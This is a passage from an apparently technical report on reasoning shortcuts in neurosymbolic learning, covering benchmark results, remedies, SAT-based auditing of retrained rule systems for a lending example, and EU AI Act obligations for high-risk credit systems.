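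The result assumes unlimited data and training that reaches the best possible fit.

In practice, the trouble usually comes from the third condition, which depends on the rules, the combinations in the data, the loss and the design of the network. A lender could meet it for the loan rule by giving the stable_income network only payslips and the recent_default network only credit files, provided neither source reveals anything about the other concept. To approve the right applicants, the networks must classify stable incomes as stable and clean records as clean. To refuse an applicant with an unstable income and a clean record, the system must classify her income as unstable, because her credit file looks like that of an approved applicant. Likewise, it must classify a default as a default when the applicant's income is stable. These constraints rule out all 26 unintended readings without any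 concept labels.

The data still have to include both kinds of applicant. If nobody in the data has both a stable income and a recent default, the labels no longer determine the network's output for a default.

A designer can check the third condition before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats this check as a constraint satisfaction problem, which means finding every assignment of concepts to network outputs that satisfies a set of constraints. Any solution other than the intended one is a shortcut. The paper traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints, and gives an example with four digits in which swapping 1 and 2 leaves every sum correct. rsbench, a collection of test tasks that Bortolotti and colleagues published in 2024, also includes a tool for counting shortcuts.

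### What the choice of operator changes

Changing the relaxed operators cannot remove a shortcut in which the network outputs wrong concept values that are exactly 0 or 1. All relaxations agree with Boolean logic on such inputs, so the network gets the same answers under any of them. Marconato and colleagues prove that DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) share all such shortcuts when the concepts determine the label.

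They also trained each system on MNIST addition and on deciding whether three binary digits contain an odd number of 1s, with every combination of concepts in the data for both tasks. They kept 30 networks per system that fit the labels almost perfectly and counted how many had learned a shortcut.

| Task and network | DeepProbLog (%) | Semantic loss (%) | LTN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three binary digits, read together | 100 | 100 | 100 |
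| MNIST addition, read together | 96.7 | 82.9 | 100 |
| Either task, read separately | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reading the digits separately therefore prevented shortcuts, but complete data did not. Only the correct reading then fits these tasks. With three digits, swapping 0 and 1 turns an odd number of 1s into an even number, so the swapped reading doesn't fit. In the addition task, pairs such as 4 + 4 = 8 determine each digit.

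The operators do matter when the network is uncertain. Suppose the car must stop, and the network gives 0.5 for "pedestrian" and 0.5 for "red light". The product OR gives 0.75, so training keeps raising the values until at least one reaches 1, even though the labels don't indicate which. The Łukasiewicz OR gives 1, so training stops and both concepts can stay undecided. An even mix of "both present" and "neither present" also gives 0.5 for each concept, but those two cases have different labels, so Łukasiewicz violates the fourth condition. According to the overview, LTN meets this condition when its operators come from a t-norm and t-conorm, but this calculation shows that the Łukasiewicz pair is an exception.

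The choice of operator can also affect how well training finds the correct reading when no other reading is possible. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) compared operators on MNIST addition. Digit accuracy was 91.7% with the product, 87.5% with Łukasiewicz and 82.9% with Gödel. Computing the same product through logarithms gave 90.5%, so differences of about a point mean little.

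### Correct sums from misread digits

Researchers need tasks whose true concepts are known to detect shortcuts, so that they can score labels and concepts separately. rsbench provides such tasks, including MNIST Half and BDD-OIA. In van Krieken and colleagues' tests on BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog scored far higher on action labels than on concepts.

MNIST-EvenOdd, another rsbench task, shows why this happens. Marconato and colleagues used a version whose training set contains only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The even pairs are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, and the odd pairs are 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9, each in both orders. A network that reads 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 4 as 5, 6 as 5 and 8 as 7 gets all the even sums right.

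Six readings of the even digits and six of the odd digits satisfy the equations, giving 36 combinations. The paper counts seven of each, but only six keep every digit between 0 and 9. Every wrong reading of the even digits gets all five wrong, as does every wrong reading of the odd digits. This explains how a system can score almost 100 for sums and almost 0 for digits.

The researchers tried three remedies on networks that read digits separately: a reconstruction loss, an entropy penalty that encourages the network to use all ten digits equally often, and labels for images of 4 and 9. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

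| Training | DeepProbLog: sums | DeepProbLog: digits | Semantic loss: sums | Semantic loss: digits | LTN: sums | LTN: digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 85.1 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 0.1 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 98.1 | 0.1 | 99.4 | 0.1 | 81.9 | 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 21.5 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Entropy penalty and labels | 91.9 | 88.0 | 99.4 | 41.5 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
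| All three | 95.4 | 96.2 | 99.5 | 47.2 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

Neither reconstruction nor the entropy penalty prevents a network from exchanging each digit with the one five places away, so that 0 becomes 5, 1 becomes 6, and so on. All the training sums stay correct (0 + 6 becomes 5 + 1), no two digits merge, and the network outputs each digit exactly as often as it would under the correct reading.

Labels for 4 and 9 rule out every shortcut in theory, because fixing one even digit fixes all the even digits, and likewise for the odd ones. But adding only these labels left DeepProbLog and LTN with digit scores near zero. As Mejri found for rules, gradient descent may not find a correct solution even when one exists. Combining the labels with the entropy penalty worked well for both systems, but less well for the semantic loss, where a separate part of the network predicts the sum and can get it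 right without relying on the reported digits.

### Paying for better concepts

A second task can replace concept labels if it uses the same concepts differently. Marconato and colleagues trained networks to predict the sum, the product or both, using only three pairs of digits (0 and 1, 0 and 2, 1 and 3). The table gives the F1 scores for digits.

| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
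| Sum only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Product only | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Both | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

A network can read 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 and still get the sums right. The product rules this out, because 1 × 3 would become 0 × 4. In the product-only runs, neither system ever read a 2 correctly, despite averages of 76 and 78, because the digit 2 appears only in 0 × 2, where its value makes no difference.

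A lender could use a second product in the same way. Suppose it also offers secured loans, for which only a recent default matters, and it knows the correct decisions for both products. The number of readings that fit falls from 27 to 4, and recent_default is right in all four. They differ only in stable_income, and only for people who have defaulted. The lender does need a second set of reliable decisions about the same kind of applicant.

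Labelling concepts directly is the most dependable remedy, but on real data it is expensive and incomplete. The BDD-OIA training set has about 16,000 pictures with 21 concepts each, or roughly 336,000 concept labels. In the 2023 tests, these labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, while its action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. The entropy penalty needs no concept labels, but it raised the concept score only to 48.1. Part of the shortfall came from the labels. In many pictures, annotators had marked the concepts needed for "turn left" as absent, and every version of the system learned to do the same.

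### Encoding the rules as a matrix

Takemura and Inoue tried to reduce shortcuts by changing how a system encodes its rules. They store the rules in a matrix of zeros and ones, with one row per rule and one column for each atom and each negated atom. To enforce a constraint such as "never a AND b", they add an atom z that becomes true when the constraint fails, and train the network to keep z false. The matrix calculation is equivalent to the Łukasiewicz AND.

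One test examined whether networks would satisfy a rule by denying its condition. The researchers removed every label for the digit 6 and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees. A network could satisfy this rule by never calling a rotated image a 9, without learning what a 6 looks like. The systems compared included NeurASP, which uses a logic solver to compute gradients, and DeepStochLog, which uses probabilistic grammars.

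| System | Accuracy on all digits (%) | Rotated 6 not read as 9 (%) | 6 recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No logic | 88.4 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepProbLog | 87.2 | 93.7 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 76.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| LTN | 60.5 | 99.6 | 7.8 |
| NeurASP | 87.6 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0 | 35.0 | 97.7 |
| Matrix method | 96.7 | 77.7 | 92.3 |

A rotated 6 looks like a 9, so a high figure in the middle column suggests that the network is wrongly treating the condition as false. The matrix method made this error for most images but still learned to recognise 6s. When the researchers hid the digit 9 instead, the matrix method recognised 65.6% of 9s and DeepStochLog recognised 96.2%, while the other logic-based systems recognised none.

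Takemura and Inoue attribute their improvement to an encoding that requires each atom to be close to 0 or 1, but their formula doesn't require this. It counts the rule as fully satisfied whenever the value for "9" is no higher than the value for "6", even if both are 0.1. The reason for the improvement is therefore unclear.

Their other main test used MNIST Half, where the original training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. They measured accuracy on the digits 0 to 4 and then added more sums.

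| System | Original four sums (%) | Plus 0 + 2 (%) | Plus 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| LTN | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| NeurASP, pairs listed | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| Matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |

A system that gets the original sums right must read 0 and 1 correctly, which is enough for about 41% accuracy. So the two systems at 41.1% could have learned a shortcut that misreads 2, 3 and 4. LTN and DeepProbLog scored too low to have learned even the sums, which suggests that their training failed rather than that they learned shortcuts. Van Krieken and colleagues, however, got 42.8% from DeepProbLog on MNIST Half.

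The systems also received different information. The matrix rules specify the intended digits, so if the sum is 5, the first digit must be 2 and the second must be 3. The other systems' rules accept any pair with the right sum. The matrix method's gains may come from its more specific rules.

In another test, the label was the remainder after dividing the sum by 9. Replacing a 0 with a 9 doesn't change that label, so a system that treats them as the same digit gets about 90% of digits right. With 25,600 training examples, DeepProbLog reached 89.5% and the matrix method 63.5%.

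### Flagging concepts the labels leave open

A lender that can't eliminate a shortcut can still find out which concepts are in doubt. BEARS averages the concept probabilities of several networks, so its answer is uncertain wherever the networks all fit the labels but have learned different meanings for a concept.

Networks trained independently might all learn the same reading. If each has a 55% chance of learning the swap, as in van Krieken and colleagues' two-digit experiment, five networks will all agree about 7% of the time. BEARS therefore adds a loss term that favors disagreement between networks about concepts.

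BEARS improved calibration on MNIST Half but barely changed how many digits the system read correctly, so it is mainly useful for flagging concepts that may not mean what their names say. The lender can use it to decide which concepts to label first, rather than labelling them all. If the networks disagree about recent_default, the lender should also stop giving it as a reason for refusals until someone has checked it. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a few networks may not cover every interpretation that fits the data.

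### Hidden labels in SATNet

SATNet, which Wang, Donti and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns the rules themselves from examples. This neural-network layer works as a smooth version of a solver for weighted logical constraints. When connected to an image network, it solved 63.2% of test Sudoku puzzles given as pictures of digits, apparently after being trained without labels for the individual pictures.

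Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* that SATNet had been getting labels for the digit pictures after all. The training loss covered the whole grid, including the digits given in the puzzle, so the image network was trained on the label of each picture. When the researchers removed this information, accuracy fell to 0%. SATNet had depended on labels its designers had not noticed, rather than on a shortcut, which would still have produced right answers. In 2021, Topan, Rolnick and Si got around the problem by first training the image network to group similar pictures.

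SATNet's rules were also unreadable, because they existed only as weights. In *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) converted these weights into explicit, weighted logical rules. An exact solver using the rules solved every test puzzle, including those SATNet got wrong. The researchers also proved that the extracted rules were equivalent to the true ones.

That proof gives an auditor strong evidence about the rules, but none about how a network reads pictures. If a network reads every 3 as a 7 and every 7 as a 3, a valid Sudoku grid stays valid. The same is true for all 9! = 362,880 ways to rename the nine digits.

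### Choosing the cases to check

The most direct way to check a concept is to have people label a sample and compare their labels with the network's outputs. The sample must include cases where a shortcut and the intended concept would give different labels, but a random sample may contain very few of them.

The lender's network from the start of this section confuses the two reasons for refusal. Suppose 90% of applicants have a stable income and no default, 5% have an unstable income and a default, and 5% have only one of the two problems. The network outputs the right value of recent_default for the first two groups and the wrong value for the third, so its accuracy on a random sample would be about 95%. An auditor who used payslips and credit files to pick ten applicants with only one problem would see ten errors.

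She should also check each concept separately, since an average can hide one that is always wrong, as it did for the digit 2. A confusion matrix, which is a table of true concepts against predicted ones, shows what the network predicts for each true concept. For this lender, the table should cover combinations of the two concepts. It would then show that the network predicts "stable income, no default" correctly but mistakes "stable income, default" for "unstable income, no default".

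## Auditing a rule system while it is tuned

An auditor who compares recent_default with credit files in January checks only the network as it was that month. The fourth premise of the audit argument is that further training preserves fidelity, readability and the meanings of the symbols.

### What an audit has to establish

For a system that keeps changing, an auditor needs to answer four questions:

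- Which rules ran when the system decided a given case?
- Why did the system decide the case that way?
- What has changed since the last version?
- Which properties, such as "nobody with a recent default gets a loan", still hold?

Finding out which rules ran mostly requires good records. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant in February, retrains the system in March and receives her complaint in April. Running the current system on her file shows only what the lender would decide now. To reproduce the February decision, the lender needs the rules, weights, cut-offs and predicate networks from February, along with her data as it stood on the day of the decision. Each entry in the decision log should therefore identify the version of every part and record the truth values the predicates produced. If the system decides by sampling, as the diffusion model does, the entry should also include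 the random seed.

After restoring the old version, the auditor can explain the decision by changing one fact at a time. If the applicant had a stable income and a recent default, removing the default turns the refusal into an approval. This explanation applies only to the version that decided her case. If the March version no longer considers defaults, advice to wait until her default is no longer recent would be out of date.

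The questions about changes and properties require a comparison between versions. How hard that is depends on what training changed.

### Three kinds of tuning

Comparing the printed rules line by line is the obvious way to look for changes, but it can miss a great deal.

| What training changed | What the printed rules show | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicates under fixed rules | No difference | Everyone whose truth values changed |
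| Weights inside rules | No difference, or new numbers if the lender prints the weights | Whether any decision changed |
| The choice of rules | The new wording | Whether the new wording matters, and shifts among candidates too weak to print |

When only the predicates change, the comparison correctly shows that approval still depends on the same two atoms in the same way. But suppose January's network marks 100 of 1,000 applicants as recent defaulters and March's network also marks 100, but only 70 people are on both lists. The value of recent_default has changed for 60 people, although the rule and the number of people marked are the same. To find those 60, the lender has to run both networks on the same applicants. A threshold predicate is easier to audit because the lender can print the threshold next to the rule, where anyone can see that 24 months has become 23.1.

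Printing the weights helps less, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. For example, the loan neuron that drifted until it ignored defaults starts approving applicants with a stable income and a definite default when the weight on the default falls below 0.7. A drop from 1.3 to 0.75 leaves the decisions about these applicants unchanged, but a further drop to 0.65 reverses all of them. Riegel and colleagues' weight constraints would prevent this change, but they still allow decisions to change for applicants with uncertain inputs.

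When training changes the choice of rules, the printed text can change more than the logic does. "Approve IF NOT (NOT stable_income OR recent_default)" looks new but is equivalent to the original rule. The text can also stay the same when the system's behavior changes, because ∂ILP doesn't print rules with low selection weights. If the weight of an unprinted rule rises from 0.05 to 0.09, the truth value of its conclusion after ten inference steps can rise from 0.40 to 0.61, which is enough to reverse a decision with a cut-off of 0.5.

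### Asking a solver who is affected

For crisp rules, a program can compare the decisions instead of the wording. A SAT solver searches for truth values that make a Boolean formula true, and reports that the formula is unsatisfiable if none exist.

Let a stand for stable_income and b for recent_default. The old rule approves if "a AND NOT b", and the new rule approves if "a". Let p stand for the old rule's decision. The new rule's decision is simply a, so it needs no symbol of its own. The lender gives the solver five clauses, all of which must be true:

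| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| NOT p OR a | The old rule approves only people with a stable income |
| NOT p OR NOT b | The old rule approves nobody with a recent default |
| p OR NOT a OR b | The old rule approves everyone with a stable income and no recent default |
| p OR a | At least one version approves |
| NOT p OR NOT a | At least one version refuses |

If a is false, "p OR a" requires p to be true and "NOT p OR a" requires p to be false, so a must be true. Then "NOT p OR NOT a" requires p to be false, and "p OR NOT a OR b" requires b to be true. The solver therefore returns "a and b", which describes an applicant with a stable income and a recent default. The old rule refuses this applicant and the new rule approves them.

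To check whether anyone else is affected, the lender adds the clause "NOT a OR NOT b", which excludes this answer, and runs the solver again. The formula is now unsatisfiable, so these applicants are the only group whose decisions changed. In a system with many atoms, the solver might return thousands of combinations, and the lender would need another program to summarise them.

The same method can test whether a property still holds. To check that nobody with a recent default gets a loan, the lender searches for an approved applicant with b true. Under the old rule, that applicant would have to satisfy "a AND NOT b AND b", which is impossible, so the property holds. Under the new rule, the applicant only has to satisfy "a AND b", which is possible, so the property no longer holds. The lender can also search for someone whom the old rule approves and the new one refuses. No such person exists,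 so everyone approved under the old rule is still approved.

The solver identifies the affected group, but the lender has to find the group's size from its own records. The lender also has to tell the solver which combinations of atoms are possible. Otherwise, if the atoms include "at least 12 months of pay" and "at least 24 months of pay", the solver could return an applicant who meets the longer requirement but not the shorter one.

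No known method solves every SAT problem quickly, but solvers handle many large formulas well. Chip designers routinely use them to confirm that a redesigned circuit behaves like the original, and their tools should also work on rounded logic gate networks. Fieldhouse and Tang (2026), in *Silicon Aware Neural Networks*, converted such networks gate by gate into the circuit descriptions that chip-design software uses. They tested the resulting circuit by simulation, which covers only the inputs tried, whereas a formal comparison of two versions would cover every input.

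### When the solver's answer is incomplete

The version check above assumes that every atom is either true or false, and that each atom has the same value in both versions.

Soft values break the assumption that atoms are either true or false. In the table below, the old loan neuron has a weight of 1.3 on both inputs, and the new one has a weight of 0.2 on the default. Both neurons have a bias of 1.2 and a cut-off of 0.5.

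| stable_income | recent_default | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

The applicant in the last row rounds to "stable income, no recent default". A check of the crisp rules would show her group as unaffected, but the lender used to refuse her and now approves her. To find such cases, the lender needs a solver for numerical inequalities, which here would look for values satisfying 1.3(1 − a) + 1.3b > 0.7 and 1.3(1 − a) + 0.2b ≤ 0.7. These inequalities are linear, so finding an example is easy, but the affected group no longer has a short description like "a and b". Product logic multiplies the unknown values, and logistic functions add exponentials, so those systems are harder to check.

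Neural predicates break the assumption that an atom has the same value in both versions. Suppose the lender retrains the network for b (recent_default) and keeps the rule "a AND NOT b". The old and new formulas are identical, so the solver correctly proves that they never disagree, but the proof does not cover changes in b. Using separate symbols for the old and new values of b does not solve the problem, because the solver would immediately return an applicant for whom the old value is true and the new one false, without showing that any real bank statement produces those values.

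To prove that no such cases exist, the lender would have to encode both networks and define which inputs count as realistic bank statements. This is rarely practical, so the lender has to test the networks on a sample instead. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen applicants gets a different value, the lender can be 95% confident that the change affects fewer than about 0.1% of similar applicants. Every value could still have flipped within a rare group. The test also can't show which version is right when the two disagree, so the auditor needs labelled cases, including some that would expose a reasoning shortcut.

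If training changed both the rules and the predicates, the lender can run the old rules with the new predicates and the new rules with the old predicates. Comparing the results shows how much each change contributed.

### Proofs about trained gate networks

In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence that solvers can check learned rules. They trained logic gate networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five tabular tasks, rounded them, and translated them into SAT problems.

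One property they tested was fairness, which requires a confident decision about one person to match the decision about anyone who differs only in a sensitive attribute such as gender or ethnicity. They defined confidence as the winning class's share of all true outputs. With 90 true outputs for "approve" and 30 for "refuse", the confidence is 0.75. The solver received two copies of the network and searched for a pair of people whose decisions broke the requirement. If it found none, the property held for every possible pair, including people unlike anyone in the data.

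Kresse and colleagues repeated this search to find the lowest confidence threshold at which each network was fair. They gave the solver eight hours per network, and it finished in time for every network on four of the five data sets. On German Credit, the data set closest to the loan example, the solver ran out of time on most networks with more than 100 gates per layer. German Credit has 16 features, while the other data sets have 7 to 9. Enlarging the output layer also slowed the solver considerably, but enlarging the earlier layers made little difference.

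The largest of these networks had about 900 gates, compared with 61 million in Petersen and colleagues' image classifier, so the results do not show that the method works at that scale. They are still encouraging compared with earlier work on ordinary neural networks. Kresse and colleagues cite a study by Biswas and Rajan in which the solver found unfair cases or ran out of time, but never proved a network fair. The two methods define fairness slightly differently, so the comparison is rough.

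An auditor should also ask which cases a fairness proof leaves out. If the proof covers only decisions made with confidence above 0.8, a borderline applicant could still get a different decision because of her gender. A proof can even cover no cases at all. In a related test, the researchers asked whether small changes to numerical features could reverse a confident decision. For the largest of these changes on the Adult income data, the guarantee against reversal held only at confidence levels that no possible input could reach. The researchers checked for this and reported it, as anyone presenting such a proof to an auditor should.

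Kresse and colleagues gave two inputs to one network. A version check, which gives the same input to two networks, would involve formulas of similar size, so their method would probably work there too, but they did not test this.

### Freezing the extracted rules

A lender can avoid most of these checks by not tuning the rules after the audit. *From MLPs to Logic*, which Alsowail, Ho and Mackie presented at a workshop in July 2026, describes a system of this kind for medical data. They trained an ordinary neural network and fitted a decision tree to its predictions. They then turned each path through the tree into a rule, built a new network from the fixed rules, and removed rules that contributed little.

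| System | Breast cancer: rules | Breast cancer: accuracy (%) | Diabetes: rules | Diabetes: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neural network | none | 94 | none | 77 |
| All extracted rules | 14 | 89 | 31 | 72 |
| Selected rules | 4 | 92 | 8 | 73 |

The new network tests conditions such as "greater than the threshold", and each test outputs exactly 0 or 1. The derivative of each test is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent could not move the thresholds, although the paper calls the tests differentiable. Because the inputs to the network's product operators are all 0 or 1, the operators give the same results as Boolean logic. The network therefore runs the rules as printed, and a solver could compare two versions of them.

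It is less clear how well the rules match the original network. Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity as the share of cases in which the decision tree and the network agree, but they do not report it. With accuracies of 92% and 94%, the four breast cancer rules and the original network could disagree on between 2% and 14% of patients. This disagreement matters if a hospital keeps using the original network and shows doctors the rules as an explanation.

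The accuracy gained by removing rules is also uncertain. The published breast cancer figures are consistent with a test set of 171 patients, so the rise from 89% to 92% amounts to five or six more patients classified correctly. The paper describes only a training set and a test set, which suggests that the researchers chose the rules using the same patients they used to measure the final accuracy.

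Alsowail and colleagues did not test later tuning. Frozen rules can become outdated as patients or applicants change. The designer would then have to extract new rules, and an auditor would need to compare them with the old ones.

### Checking each change to the facts

Li and colleagues designed CPUNeSy to accept new facts and rules but check each one first. A language model reads a source, such as a contract, and proposes facts and rules. A program called the certificate gate admits a proposal only if it has the right form and the source supports it. The gate also rejects any proposed fact that uses a predicate reserved for conclusions. In a lending system, for example, the model could propose `recent_default` as a fact but not `approve`, which the system would have to derive from the rules.

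The system records the facts and rules behind each conclusion. If someone deletes a fact, the system deletes every stored conclusion that depends on it. When the stored facts or rules change in other ways, the system rechecks the remaining conclusions or derives them again. If a credit bureau withdraws a default that it recorded by mistake, a lender with such records could find every refusal that relied on that default without reviewing its other decisions.

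The gate's source check caught some errors, but it also blocked correct answers. In one experiment, two language models answered questions about contracts, and the system read each contract twice. The table shows how many answers the source check withheld after both readings had agreed on them.

| Language model | Wrong answers before the check | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld |
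|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 252 | 63 | 51 |
| Seed | 128 | 8 | 14 |

Most wrong answers went undetected. Li and colleagues say their certificates guarantee that the reasoning from the admitted facts is valid, but not that the model understood the source correctly. Their main experiments also measured answers to fixed questions, not how well the system updates its conclusions when facts change.

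CPUNeSy doesn't use gradient training. Its dependency records would be less useful in a system that does, because one training step can change every weight in a predicate's network. Every conclusion that used the predicate would then need rechecking, although the records would still show which decisions did not use it.

Few studies follow the same rules or concepts through repeated retraining. Kresse and colleagues verified finished networks, Alsowail and colleagues froze their rules, and Li and colleagues tested a system without gradient training. The closest evidence comes from single training runs and is mixed. Towell and Shavlik reported that training did not significantly shift the meaning of their network's units, but Evans and Grefenstette's system learned to read digits in reverse. Neither result shows how often an audited system would drift over months of new data.

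### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include creditworthiness assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

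Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify substantial modifications. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their output. A system's instructions must also describe any changes the provider, usually the developer, planned in advance. Neither article requires human-readable rules. Article 12 also doesn't mention version numbers for weights or predicates, although a lender could hardly reconstruct an old decision without them.

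A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Paragraph 4 of *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the assessment must have covered those changes. The 2026 amendments replaced only paragraph 3 of Article 43, so this exception still applies.

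Some kinds of tuning are easier to define in advance than others. A lender could document that training may move the income threshold only between 22 and 26 months. Under the crisp loan rule, this could change decisions only for applicants within that range. The lender could also use a formula like the one in *Logic of Hypotheses*, where training chooses one of three conditions but can't remove the condition about defaults. Before release, it could use a solver to prove that none of the three versions approves anyone with a recent default.

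It is much harder to specify how a neural predicate may change. The lender could promise a minimum accuracy on a fixed set of labelled cases, but Article 43 does not define how precisely a provider must describe future changes. Technical standards may eventually clarify this, and Data Protection Report notes that the postponement gives the EU's standards committee time to publish them.

Under Article 43 of the Act, the provider of a credit system carries out the conformity assessment itself and doesn't need an outside auditor. The provider must also monitor the system after release. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

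A bank that buys a system and retrains it may take on the provider's duties. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that when a modification results in a high-risk system, whoever made it may become the system's new provider. The amended Act requires the original provider to share technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing, unless that provider had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

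Retraining can also bring an older system under the high-risk duties. According to The Legal 500, high-risk systems released before the relevant date generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that launches a system in November 2027 and retrains it monthly would therefore need to know when retraining counts as a significant design change.
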